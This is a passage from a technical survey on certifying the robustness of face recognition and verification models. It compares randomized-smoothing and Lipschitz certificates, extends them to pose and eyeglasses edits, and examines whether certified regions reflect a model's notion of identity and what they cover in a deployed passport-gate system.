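To turn it into a radius, suppose the gallery stores one embedding for each person, c₁ for the traveller and c₂ for her sister, and the system picks the nearest. The boundary between the two is the flat surface halfway between c₁ and c₂. The distance from g(x) to that surface is

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

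and g cannot reach it unless the input moves by at least γ/L. The formula that Pautov and colleagues print has ‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator, but the last step of their own proof gives the version above. The difference matters for lookalikes. When two gallery embeddings of length 1 are less than 60 degrees apart, the printed formula gives a radius that is too large.

Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, certify image search with a simpler margin. Let d be the distance from g(x) to the nearest wrong gallery image minus the distance to the nearest right one. By the triangle inequality, the nearest image stays a right one as long as g moves by less than d/2. They also prove a tighter limit on the movement,

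‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ 2(2Φ(‖x − y‖/2σ) − 1),

which levels off at 2 because two averages of unit vectors can't be further apart than that. Solving for the input distance gives a radius of 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/8).

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, apply the idea to voices, which speaker recognition models also turn into embeddings of length 1. They observe that only movement from c₁ towards c₂ can change the answer, so they track a single number,

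φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

The value φ lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds ½ exactly when the traveller is closer than her sister. It therefore behaves like a vote share, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(φ).

The three bounds are close in practice. The table compares them for a traveller and her sister whose gallery embeddings are 70 degrees apart, using the corrected formula for the bound from Pautov's group. In the middle column, g(x) equals the traveller's gallery embedding. In the last column, g(x) has length 0.8 and points 20 degrees away from the traveller's embedding, towards her sister's.

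| Certificate | No disagreement under noise | 20° off, length 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pautov and colleagues | 0.72σ | 0.26σ |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.74σ | 0.26σ |
| Korzh and colleagues | 0.80σ | 0.26σ |

All three are very loose in the middle column. The average embedding can have length 1 only if every noisy copy produces the same embedding, and then no change to the input would alter the smoothed answer. Counting votes for names would certify a radius of 3.2σ if all 10,000 samples agreed. Korzh and colleagues likewise found that smoothing class probabilities gave larger radii than their own method, which they recommend for models without class probabilities.

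### Why the two nearest people are not always enough

Pautov et al. and Korzh et al. both compute the radius from the two nearest gallery embeddings. This can miss the nearest decision boundary, which may belong to someone other than the second-nearest person.

Suppose the traveller's gallery embedding points at 0 degrees, her sister's at −40 and a stranger's at 75, all in one plane. The smoothed embedding of the traveller's new photograph points at 15 degrees and has length 0.8. Her sister's embedding is the second nearest to it, 55 degrees away, and the stranger's is 60 degrees away. But the boundary with the stranger, at 37.5 degrees, is closer to the new embedding than the boundary with the sister, at −20 degrees. The formula of Korzh and colleagues gives 0.61σ for the sister and 0.39σ for the stranger, so only 0.39σ is a valid certificate for the match to the traveller.

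The fix is to compute the radius against every other person in the gallery and keep the smallest. The margin that Wu and colleagues use doesn't have this problem, because the embedding can safely move by half of d against all the wrong images at once. The error would usually be small in a gallery of unrelated people, where most pairs of embeddings are about equally far apart. It is more likely to matter when the gallery contains close relatives.

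### Sampling and its cost

The analyst has to estimate g(x) from a finite number of noisy copies, and the sampling noise makes the estimated average look further from a gallery embedding than the true average is. Pautov and colleagues remove this bias by computing two averages from independent samples, subtracting the gallery embedding from each, and taking the dot product. The errors in the two averages are unrelated, so they cancel in expectation. On photographs of birds and everyday objects, with σ = 1, the procedure failed to reach an answer for 1% to 4% of images.

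Wu and colleagues instead subtract an allowance for sampling error from the margin d. With 100,000 samples and 128-dimensional embeddings, the allowance is about 0.07. It would be barely larger for 512-dimensional embeddings, because it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the dimension. When they used 10,000 samples, the allowance rose to about 0.2, and the share of correctly matched images they had to reject rose from roughly 4% to 14%.

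The method took about three minutes per image on one graphics processor. It also averages the embeddings of the gallery images, so preparing a gallery of a million faces at that speed would take the same processor nearly six years. An operator would do this only once per enrolled photograph and could use many faster processors, but each new probe would still need its own samples.

Averaging can also make recognition less accurate. Korzh and colleagues report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Smoothing raised it from 0.34% to 0.89% for one speaker model and from 1.17% to 1.40% for another.

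### From the nearest person to a threshold

Korzh and colleagues say that their certificate can't be applied directly to verification because it needs two competing identities. But a threshold can replace the competing identity. The next few lines derive this from the results above; it is not a theorem from their paper.

Let e be the embedding of the passport photo, and let s(x) = ⟨g(x), e⟩. This is the average similarity between the passport photo and noisy copies of the gate photo. Suppose the gate declares a match when s is at least T. Since every similarity lies between −1 and 1, (1 + s)/2 lies between 0 and 1, and the argument for vote shares applies to it. The decision stays the same for every change shorter than

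R = σ |Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + T)/2)|.

For the traveller, with s = 0.64 and T = 0.5, R is 0.24σ. For her sister, with s = 0.42, it is 0.12σ. This formula applies only if the gate uses the average g without rescaling it. Face recognition systems rescale ordinary embeddings to length 1, but doing that to g would change the similarity.

These radii are small because the average gives little information about how the similarity varies under noise. An average of 0.64 could come from values all near 0.64 or from a mixture of 1 and −1. The proof has to allow for the mixture, whose average can change quickly when the noise shifts slightly.

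Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the variance to exclude such cases. They certify models that output a number instead of a class, and a similarity score is such a number. If C is the variance of the output under noise, the average moves by less than t for every change shorter than

R = σ√(ln(1 + t²/C)).

For verification, t is the gap between the average similarity and the threshold, which is 0.14 for the traveller. If the traveller's similarity has a standard deviation of 0.1 under noise, then C = 0.01 and R = 1.04σ, more than four times the radius obtained from the average alone.

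Zhang and Frank tighten the bound further by measuring how steeply the average changes at x. If the average is flat at x, the traveller's radius grows to about 1.22σ. They tested the method on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, so how much it helps with face similarities has yet to be measured.

### Voting on the match

An operator can label each noisy copy "match" or "non-match" and take the majority label instead of averaging similarities. This makes verification a two-class classification problem, whoever the two people are, so ordinary randomized smoothing applies.

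In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) certify match decisions for perceptual hashes, short codes that platforms use to recognise copies of known images. Their system, DualShield, adds independent noise to both the reference image and the new image, and runs the original matcher on each noisy pair. The usual voting procedure then gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower bound on the winning answer's probability.

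The proof treats the two images as one long input. If an attacker changes only the new image, the combined input changes by the same distance, so the radius for the pair also applies to the new image. With only two possible answers, the simpler radius formula gives the same radius as the full one, because the two answers' shares add up to one.

The next table applies the four approaches to the same invented pairs. It assumes that similarities under noise are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and ignores sampling error. With a threshold of 0.5, the traveller then matches on 92% of noisy copies, and her sister fails to match on 79%.

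| Information used | Traveller stays a match | Sister stays a non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity and the Lipschitz constant of g | 0.18σ | 0.10σ |
| Average similarity, exact bound | 0.24σ | 0.12σ |
| Average similarity and variance | 1.04σ | 0.70σ |
| Votes for match or non-match | 1.40σ | 0.80σ |

Voting does best here because most noisy copies fall on the right side of the threshold, and a vote ignores how far beyond it they fall. The system it certifies differs slightly from those in the other rows because it returns the majority decision instead of comparing an average with a threshold. Voting also needs new samples if the operator changes T, unless the operator has stored the individual similarities.

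DualShield adds a second defence, in which the owner alters an image slightly before publishing it so that later copies match it more firmly. Across eight hashing models, the average certified radius was 0.252 with voting alone and 0.299 with the alteration added. The alteration would be less useful at a passport gate, because the gate camera takes a new photo of the traveller, whereas an attacker's modified copy is made from the altered image.

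With σ = 0.1, 5,000 samples and an error rate of 0.001, the procedure can certify a radius of at most 0.2993, and seven of the eight models averaged exactly that. Nearly every sample for nearly every pair was a match, so the number of samples set the radius, and the figure of 0.299 gives little information about how robust the matchers are.

The radius is also tiny for images of 512 by 512 pixels. Brightening every pixel by a tenth of a level, on the usual 256-level scale, changes the image by more than 0.3. The attacks that Sun and colleagues tried were at least 130 times larger. Attackers with full knowledge of the defended system succeeded on 0.09% of pairs at a size of 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180. DualShield made these attacks harder, since their average success rate against the original models was 98.6%, but its certificates cover none of them.

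### Limiting how fast the network can move

A Lipschitz-constrained network has a built-in limit on its sensitivity, whereas smoothing adds one after training. Paik and colleagues prove that a face recognition model can be certified for open-set verification if it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs never exceeds the distance between the two inputs.

An engineer can build such a network layer by layer, because the whole network stretches distances by at most the product of its layers' maximum stretch factors. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the maximum factor is the largest singular value of W, so dividing W by that value makes the factor 1. Most common activation functions already have a factor of 1, as Brau and colleagues explain.

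The same product makes this approach's certificates very weak for an ordinary network. If each of 50 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and the certified radius is smaller by that factor than it would be with a product of 1. The true constant may be far lower, but Brau and colleagues note that a better estimate alone doesn't guarantee useful certificates, because ordinary training isn't designed to keep the decision boundary away from the inputs.

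The radius for a pair of photographs follows from a little geometry. Let r be the length of the network's output before the system scales it to length 1, θ its angle to the embedding on file, and τ the angle that corresponds to the threshold. A change of length ε to the photograph can move the tip of the output vector to any point within a distance ε, but no further. The most that such a move can turn the vector is the angle whose sine is ε/r, which it reaches when its new direction just touches the edge of that ball. A match is therefore safe if

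ε ≤ r sin(τ − θ).

With r = 10, θ = 40° and τ = 70°, the match holds for every change up to 10 × sin 30° = 5. Similarly, a non-match, where θ is larger than τ, holds for every change shorter than r sin(θ − τ), provided θ − τ is at most 90°.

The formula depends on r, the length of the feature vector, even though the system discards this length before it compares two faces. This is because the same shift of the tip can turn a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. Paik and colleagues likewise report that their certified radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector.

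This helps explain their warning that applying a training method to typical face recognition systems gives very small radii. The ArcFace training rule depends on the angles between vectors, not their length. A model can therefore get the angles right while producing vectors of length 0.1, which would reduce the radius in the example from 5 to 0.05. Multiplying every output by 100 wouldn't help, because the network would then also stretch distances by up to 100 times, cancelling the gain. The network has to learn to produce long vectors while staying within the limit.

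Paik and colleagues propose an alternative training method that gives much larger radii, and support it with experiments on a proof-of-concept implementation. The published ArcFace and FaceNet models would have to be rebuilt and retrained under the constraint to receive these certificates. Wu and colleagues chose smoothing for their retrieval system partly because they consider one family of constrained networks, built from orthogonal layers, hard to train.

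After training, certifying a photograph takes one run of such a network and involves no sampling error. The certificate also applies to the network the operator uses, with no noise added.

### Matches that stay matches and non-matches that stay non-matches

Certified matches and certified non-matches prevent different errors, with consequences that depend on the application. At a passport gate, a certified match means that no allowed change can cause the traveller to be turned away, and a certified non-match means that no allowed change can let an impostor through. On a police watch list, the risks are reversed. A certified match means that no allowed change can help a wanted person evade detection, and a certified non-match means that none can trigger a false alarm about a passer-by.

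The threshold trades one kind of protection for the other. Take a 1-Lipschitz model with r = 10, a genuine pair 40 degrees apart and an impostor pair 85 degrees apart:

| Threshold angle τ | Genuine pair stays a match | Impostor pair stays a non-match |
|---|---|---|
| 70° | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 60° | 3.4 | 4.2 |

An evaluation that reports certificates for only one answer, match or non-match, can therefore mislead. For example, a matcher that accepts every pair has perfect certificates for its matches but is useless. Sun and colleagues report certificates only for matches, although their theorem covers both answers. One of their eight models, C-PDQ, reached the maximum radius of 0.2993, but it also declared a match for all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images.

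Together, the two certificates bound the error rates that operators already measure. If 3% of the genuine pairs in a test set lack a certified match at size ε, no attack of that size can raise the false non-match rate on that set above 3%. Likewise, the share of impostor pairs without a certified non-match is an upper bound on the false match rate under attack.

For smoothed models, typical certificates are too unreliable to support the second ceiling at a very low false match rate. Operators may want a rate of one in a million, but a typical smoothing certificate has an error rate of up to one in a thousand. An evaluator could lower that error rate to one in a hundred million. With 10,000 samples, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.2σ to 2.9σ. The certificates of a 1-Lipschitz model need no such adjustment. Running about 1,400 photographs of different people through the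 network once each would give a million impostor pairs to check.

In a gallery search, certifying that a stranger matches nobody requires the non-match to hold against every enrolled person, so the enrolled person whose embedding is closest to the stranger's determines the radius. Certifying a correct name requires that person to stay within the threshold and closer to the probe than anyone else in the gallery. Suppose the genuine pair above, with τ = 70°, has a rival in the gallery 75 degrees from the probe, and the two gallery embeddings are 70 degrees apart. The threshold allows a change of 5.0, but the boundary with the rival is 4.4 away, so the certificate for the name covers changes up to 4.4.

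### From pixel noise to pose and eyeglasses

Pautov and colleagues name semantic changes as a direction for future work, and Korzh and colleagues consider such an extension feasible with other smoothing distributions. The extension below is a derivation, not an experimental result, and combines their bounds with the attribute noise of Pérez and colleagues.

It reuses the function from the proof for the class-based certificate,

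h(q) = f(G(w + Vᵀq)),

which turns changes in the five attributes into an altered face and then into the model's output. If f returns an embedding instead of a list of probabilities, h returns a vector of length 1, and the bounds above apply to its average over random q. With attribute noise of covariance Σ, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) again takes the place of ‖δ‖/σ.

A vote on the match then gives the simplest certificate. If a share p of the randomly altered faces match the photograph on file, the decision stays "match" for every δ with

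√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With Σ = M⁻¹, the left side equals 1 at the edge of the attribute budget. If attribute noise produces the same similarities as in the table of four approaches, the vote certifies the traveller's match for changes up to 1.40 times the budget, but her sister's non-match only up to 0.80 times. The earlier example of a slight turn, a wider smile and a move towards glasses has a size of 0.93, so the certificate guarantees that the traveller would still pass after such a change, but not that her sister would still fail.

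Unlike the class-based method, this version needs no rule for turning similarities into probabilities, a rule that Pérez and colleagues do not state. It also allows the photograph on file to be a real one taken on another day, rather than the unaltered original of the same generated face. The altered faces must still come from the generator, and the guarantee still applies only to the smoothed system.

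The 1-Lipschitz certificate is harder to transfer to semantic perturbations because its radius is measured in pixel distance. Brightening ArcFace's crop by 10% moves it by about 19, so a certified radius of 5 covers a brightness change of about 2.6%. For a turn of the head, the analyst would also need a proven limit on how much StyleGAN's image changes, in pixel distance, per unit of pose, and would divide the radius by that limit.

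## Reading a certified region as the model's notion of identity

Besides treating the certified region as a robustness guarantee, Pérez and colleagues propose reading it as a formal description of how a face recognition model "may model the notion of face identity".

There is a good argument for reading a certified region as the model's notion of identity. A trained network contains no definition of a person, and an outsider can only observe which images receive the same name. The set of all images that receive the traveller's name is therefore the closest thing the model has to a concept of her. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls such a set a pre-image. Attacks find individual images outside this set, while a certificate covers every image in a region inside it. The certificate also describes that region in terms people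 understand, such as how far the traveller can turn her head, or how much she can age, and still receive her own name. People could then inspect the region and object if the model tolerates too little or too much variation.

### Which attributes the attacks changed most

Pérez and colleagues first looked for this kind of information in their attacks. Each successful PGD attack spreads its change over the five attributes, and they ranked the attributes by how much of the change went into each:

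1. For each successful attack, compute δᵢ²/(εᵢ²s) for every attribute, where εᵢ is the attribute's budget and s is the overall size of the change, √(δᵀMδ).
2. Treat the five results as weighted votes, and find the attribute that wins across all the attacks.
3. Before accepting the winner, run Friedman's test, which checks whether several related measurements differ by more than chance.
4. Put the winner next in the ranking, remove it, and repeat with the remaining attributes.
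5. Compare each attribute with the one ranked just below it, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired measurements.

For example, a change of 0.3 in pose, 0.4 in smile and 0.25 in eyeglasses casts a vote of 0.39 for pose and 0.27 for each of the other two. The rankings came out as follows:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Eyeglasses | Pose | Age | Smile | Gender |
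| FaceNet (CASIA) | Eyeglasses | Age | Pose | Gender | Smile |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | Eyeglasses | Age | Pose | Gender | Smile |

Eyeglasses ranked first for all three models, and smile and gender took the last two places. For ArcFace, every neighbouring pair in the ranking differs significantly (p < 0.01). For the two FaceNet models, only the first and second places are statistically clear. The differences between third and fourth place and between fourth and fifth are not significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.30), so smile and gender may not rank below pose for those models.

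The budgets also influence the ranking, because an attack can change an attribute more if its budget is larger. If one unit of change in any attribute helped the attack equally, the best attack within the ellipsoid would give each attribute a share proportional to εᵢ², which is 45% for smile, about 17% each for pose, age and eyeglasses, and 3% for gender. Gender would come last even though the model was no less sensitive to it, so its low rank is weak evidence about the models. Smile's low rank is much stronger evidence, because the attacks made little use of smile even though it had the largest budget. Eyeglasses, pose and age have equal budgets, so comparing them is fairer, but a change of 0.5 can make glasses appear or vanish, which may alter a face more than a pose change of 0.5 does.

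The FAB attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, produced a different ranking. Gender came first for ArcFace and FaceNet (CASIA), eyeglasses came first for FaceNet (VGGFace2), and smile came last for all three. Pérez and colleagues take the PGD ranking to show which attributes a model is too sensitive to, and the FAB ranking to show which attributes it relies on, since FAB's altered faces may no longer show the same person. On this view, a model can reasonably rely on gender. However, when FAB could change only one attribute, fooling ArcFace took an average change of 28.9 budgets for gender and only 4.3 for smile. Pérez and colleagues consider those single-attribute results unreliable, and they can't explain why pose ranks so high. FAB was also a weak search, so the PGD ranking deserves more weight. Both attacks put eyeglasses in the top three and smile in the bottom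 two for every model.

Unlike the published certificates, the attack rankings can be used to compare attributes with one another. Based on the rankings, Pérez and colleagues suggest that operators could store photographs of each person with and without glasses, or ask people to take their glasses off.

### What sets the edge and shape of the region

A certificate gives an inner bound, so the model's answer may stay the same beyond the edge of the certified region. An attack on the same smoothed model could help locate where the answer changes. If the region extended to a pose change of 0.64 and the attack found a wrong name at 0.75, the answer in that direction would first change somewhere between the two.

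For some faces, the edge of the certified region may depend only on the number of samples. With matched noise at σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, no certified region can extend beyond 1.6 times the budget, even if the model assigns the same identity to every noisy face.

The shape of the region is even less informative, because the analyst chooses it. With matched noise, Σ = σM⁻¹, every certified region extends four times as far in smile as in gender, because the smile budget is four times the gender budget. The ratio would be the same for any network, including an untrained one. Only the region's scale is measured for each face, so certifying 500 faces gives 500 scales, not 2,500 separate limits on pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses.

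Equal noise gives a different region for the same face. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each attribute and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the region extends to 0.64 in both smile and gender, compared with 1.03 in smile and 0.26 in gender for matched noise at σ = 1. Both certificates can be valid, each for its own smoothed model, but neither shows that the network tolerates changes in smile better than changes in gender.

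Eiras and colleagues make a related criticism of all ball-shaped certificates, calling them "uninformative in terms of the shape of decision boundaries". A ball can extend only to the nearest boundary, however far away the boundary is in every other direction. An ellipsoid of fixed shape has the same problem, because it stops growing in all directions once it meets a boundary in one.

### Choosing the noise separately for each face

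The method of Eiras and colleagues partly solves the problem of shape. For each input, it searches for the noise that gives the certified region the largest volume. With five attributes, this means maximising the proxy radius

r × (σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄σ₅)^(1/5), where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Suppose the search starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every attribute and pA = 0.9, which gives a proxy radius of 0.64. Doubling the noise in one attribute multiplies the second factor by 1.15, so it enlarges the region only if pA stays above about 0.87. If doubling the smile noise lowers pA only to 0.89, the proxy radius rises to 0.70 and the search keeps the change. If doubling the gender noise lowers pA to 0.8, the proxy radius falls to 0.48 and the search rejects the change. The resulting region extends to 1.23 in smile and 0.61 in gender, and this time the difference comes from the model's predictions.

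The budgets no longer determine the result either. Measuring smile in different units would multiply the volume of every candidate region by the same factor, so a perfect search would still find the same region.

The analyst still chooses part of the region's shape. Eiras and colleagues keep Σ diagonal to save computation, so the ellipsoid can't tilt. If the model fails when the traveller turns right and smiles, but tolerates a right turn with a frown, the region can't show the difference. An ellipsoid centred on the face also can't show that the model tolerates a change in one direction better than its opposite, because δ and −δ always have the same size. A model might accept the traveller looking 20 years older but not ten years younger, and the certificate would give the same limit in both directions.

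Choosing the noise for each face also means each region describes a different smoothed model, so two people's regions may differ partly because of the noise. The method shows which directions a region can grow in, but the region is still an inner bound. Pérez and colleagues didn't use the method on faces.

### The effect of the gallery

Even the exact boundary would depend on who else is enrolled, as well as on the network. Suppose the nearest other person's embedding is 70 degrees from the traveller's, so the boundary between them is 35 degrees away. A change of age and glasses that moves her embedding 25 degrees towards that person leaves her name unchanged. If the operator then enrols her sister, whose embedding lies in the same direction but only 40 degrees away, the boundary moves to 20 degrees and the same altered face receives the sister's name, even though the network has not changed.

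If a closed-set gallery contains only one person, the model gives every image that person's name, so the region for that name has no limit. Pérez and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell as the gallery grew, and the true regions must shrink too. A certified region for a name therefore describes how well the model separates one face from the others in a particular gallery. A certificate for a match with a single photograph doesn't depend on the other faces, but its boundary depends on the threshold the operator sets.

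### When a certified region is too large

A certified region is not the same as the model's notion of identity, because a model that can't tell any two people apart can still have an unlimited region around every face. This happens when a model returns the same name for every image. Certified accuracy reveals the problem, since this model would identify only one person correctly in a gallery of 100,000.

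Certified accuracy doesn't expose a milder version of the same fault, because it checks only that the model names the original face correctly and then counts everything in the certified region as a success. If the region also contains faces that people would judge to be somebody else, the certificate proves that the model misidentifies them, since it guarantees that every face in the region gets the original person's name.

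Jacobsen and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance and showed how severe it can be in ordinary image classifiers. They built an ImageNet network that can run backwards and has an error rate close to a standard network's. Its final layer contains 1,000 values that determine the class and many others that don't affect it. They combined the 1,000 values from one photograph with the other values from a second, then ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient-based attack produced similar images for an ordinary network that can't run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which requires a network to use only enough of the evidence to identify the class, not all of it.

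Those changes had no size limit, so they don't contradict any certificate. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same fault inside certified regions. They studied a handwritten-digit classifier that was certified on 87% of its test images against any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read a different number. An automated method, guided by the nearest training image of another digit, made 100 altered images, and one researcher made 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits.

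At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new number for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier kept the original answer for 96% of the automated images, roughly as its certificates guaranteed, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certified region was therefore too large, even though the proof was correct.

Training for robustness can make this worse. On automatically generated images that people had relabelled at the same limit, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while a model designed to be robust gave it 8% of the time. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this kind of example than undefended ones.

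These experiments used digits and pixel changes. Five facial attributes may match human judgement better than pixel distance does, but the same fault could still occur with faces. A closed-set certificate for the traveller can't cover another enrolled person's face that the smoothed model identifies correctly, but it can cover the faces of any number of people who aren't enrolled.

A larger certified region always improves the average certified radius, even if the region extends to faces that belong to other people. ArcFace's average certified ellipsoid was larger than the budget. If the budget marked exactly where a face becomes somebody else's, the part of the ellipsoid outside it would be evidence against the model.

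### Who decides whether it is still the same person

To tell whether a region is too large, the analyst needs a standard for when a face stops being the same person. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect standard would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance measure placed every image of a person closer to that person's other images than to anyone else's, a program could recognise people without error by finding the nearest enrolled photograph. Setting exact perturbation budgets would therefore require solving face recognition itself. The analyst can still choose a budget small enough that nobody doubts the identity, but this doesn't settle how the model should treat larger changes.

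The analyst can record who appears in a photograph of a real person. A StyleGAN face belongs to nobody, so the only standard is whether people think the original and altered versions show the same person.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, collected such judgements on a large scale. They used EG3D, a face generator with explicit control of head angle, to create 600 fictional people, then varied pose, age, expression and lighting one at a time. Pose ranged from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. For each of 48,000 pairs of faces, nine people chose one of five answers from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers used the average as the true answer when testing face recognition models.

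A similar study could replace the budgets that Pérez and colleagues chose by eye. Annotators would compare each StyleGAN face with increasingly altered versions, and the budget would be the largest change at which they still agreed that it was the same person. The study would need to cover combinations of attributes, as well as eyeglasses and gender, which Liang and colleagues did not vary within a fictional person. Liang and colleagues' results can't be used to set the budgets because distances in EG3D's latent space don't correspond to distances in StyleGAN's.

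No one seems to have collected human judgements of this kind for edits made with InterFaceGAN or with newer diffusion models. Shen and colleagues checked the InterFaceGAN edits with a face recognition model.

People are also unreliable judges of strangers' faces. According to *Face masks versus sunglasses*, they are right about 80–90% of the time when deciding whether two simple photographs show the same stranger. Accuracy falls when the photographs come from different times and places, or when only one of them shows glasses. *Face masks and fake masks* notes that passport officers and police officers perform poorly too.

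People can generally recognise somebody they know despite changes of expression, lighting and viewpoint, but these changes can stop them from recognising a stranger, as *Are estimates of faces' ages less accurate when they wear sunglasses* explains. *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections* used very poor images taken from reflections in eyes, and viewers who knew the faces were 84% accurate at matching them, compared with 71% for viewers who didn't. Nobody knows a generated face, so nobody can judge its identity the way a friend could judge a real person's.

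Research on familiarity also casts doubt on the choice of attributes. The smile has the largest budget, which assumes that it has little to do with identity. But *The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing* describes work by Mileva and Burton, who found that open-mouthed smiles help people identify a face. They suggest that the shape of the smile, the teeth and the wrinkles around the mouth differ from person to person, so a generator that adds a typical smile to the traveller's face may give her one that her friends wouldn't recognise. With eyeglasses, by contrast, a model's errors may resemble human errors, because people also struggle when glasses appear or disappear, though an operator would still want to prevent them.

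Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when a model should change its answer. Looking at the faces FAB found, they say people might make some of the same mistakes as the models, and others that the models would avoid.

### Comparing regions between models and people

Certified regions are more useful for comparing models than for describing their notions of identity. If two models are tested with the same generated faces, gallery, noise and number of samples, the size of each region depends only on the estimated vote shares. A larger region for ArcFace than for FaceNet then means that ArcFace gave the original name to more of the same randomly altered faces, if the analyst counts names instead of averaging probabilities. The published averages combine several noise levels, so they are less direct evidence for ranking ArcFace above the two FaceNet models.

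Comparisons between people need more care. If the traveller has a smaller region than another passenger under the same model and noise, the model may handle her face badly, she may have a lookalike in the gallery, or the generator may alter her face more for the same amount of change, as happens with the age direction for children. A small region doesn't identify the cause, but it is a good reason to look at the altered faces.

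Averages over groups could be more informative if the groups are matched. Liang and colleagues generated six versions of each starting face, covering two genders and three racial groups, and tried to keep everything else roughly constant. The three face recognition models they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones, while human judgements of the face pairs showed no statistically significant difference between groups. If human judgements of StyleGAN's edits also showed no difference, and one group still had smaller certified regions, the edits would be a less likely explanation, and the analyst would have reason to suspect the model or the mix of faces in the gallery.

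## Differences between the certified model and the deployed system

The face recognition model at a passport gate is only one in a chain of programs that starts when a traveller looks into the camera. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) observe in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that operators rarely use a machine learning model in isolation, and that researchers have done little to establish whether a robust model makes the larger system safe.

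### One photograph through the gate

The gate handles the traveller's photograph in six steps. The table shows which steps the closed-set certificate of Pérez and colleagues covers, and which steps a certificate for a 1-Lipschitz matcher covers.

| Step | Closed-set latent certificate | 1-Lipschitz match certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The camera captures an image | No, a generator supplies the image | No |
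| A detector finds the face | No | No |
| An alignment program cuts out a standard crop | No | No |
| The model computes an embedding | Yes, as part of a smoothed model | Yes |
| The system compares it with the passport photo and applies the threshold | Only the ranking in a gallery, no threshold | Yes |
| A liveness check looks for a printed photo, a screen or a mask | No | No |

Randomized smoothing can cover more of the processing chain because its theorem holds for any base model f. The base model can therefore include the detector and the alignment program, with "no face found" as one possible output. Each noisy copy of the image must then pass through all of these steps. Lipschitz certificates are harder to extend this way, because a tiny change in the pixels can switch the detector to a different box and abruptly change the crop.

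Unless the certificate also covers face detection and the liveness check, failures in those steps add to the matcher's. Suppose 3% of genuine travellers lack a certified match for the allowed changes, and tests suggest that the same changes make the detector miss 1% of faces and the liveness check reject another 2%. The gate may then turn away up to 6% of genuine travellers, and only the matcher's 3% is backed by a proof.

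### Running the smoothed model

The gate has to run the smoothed model instead of the ordinary ArcFace for a smoothing certificate to apply, so it must process many noisy copies of every photograph.

Pérez and colleagues used 10,100 copies per face and don't report the running time. As a rough guide, the image search system of Wu's group took three minutes for 100,000 copies, or 1.8 milliseconds each. At that speed, 10,100 copies would take 18 seconds. Assuming StyleGAN needs another 10 milliseconds to generate each copy, the total would be about two minutes per face. A gate that admits a traveller every ten seconds would then need 12 graphics processors, and a service with a million queries a day would need about 1,400.

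The copies don't depend on one another, so the operator can divide them among many processors, each of which needs only enough memory to hold the model (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). Dividing the work shortens the traveller's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

The gate could also use fewer copies, because finding the majority answer takes fewer copies than proving a large radius. If 90 of 100 copies match, the operator can be 99.9% confident that most noisy copies would. But the majority can be much narrower near the edge of the certified region. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the share of correct answers from 90% to 61%. A simple vote among 100 copies would then give the wrong answer about 1% of the time, and an attacker who tries again gets new noise each time. A gate that required 99.9% confidence would usually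 abstain with 100 copies, but almost never with 1,000.

A Lipschitz-constrained model avoids this extra computation because it needs only one run per photograph. However, Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz methods work with fewer network designs and often give smaller certificates than smoothing.

### From a real photograph to a latent code

To use the latent certificate on a photograph from the camera, the operator has to invert the generator, which means finding a code whose generated image resembles the photograph. An encoder can estimate the code in one step, or a search can adjust it until the two images are close.

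Pérez and colleagues certified only generated faces, whose codes they already had, so they report no reconstruction or identity error for real photographs. An operator would have to measure both before relying on the certificate.

The identity error is the angle between the embeddings of the photograph and its reconstruction. In the original example, the traveller's gate photograph is 50 degrees from her passport photo and the threshold is 60 degrees. If inversion moves the embedding by 15 degrees, the reconstruction could be anywhere from 35 to 65 degrees from the passport photo. The gate might reject her before anyone alters the image, or it might certify a match that the real photograph would not produce.

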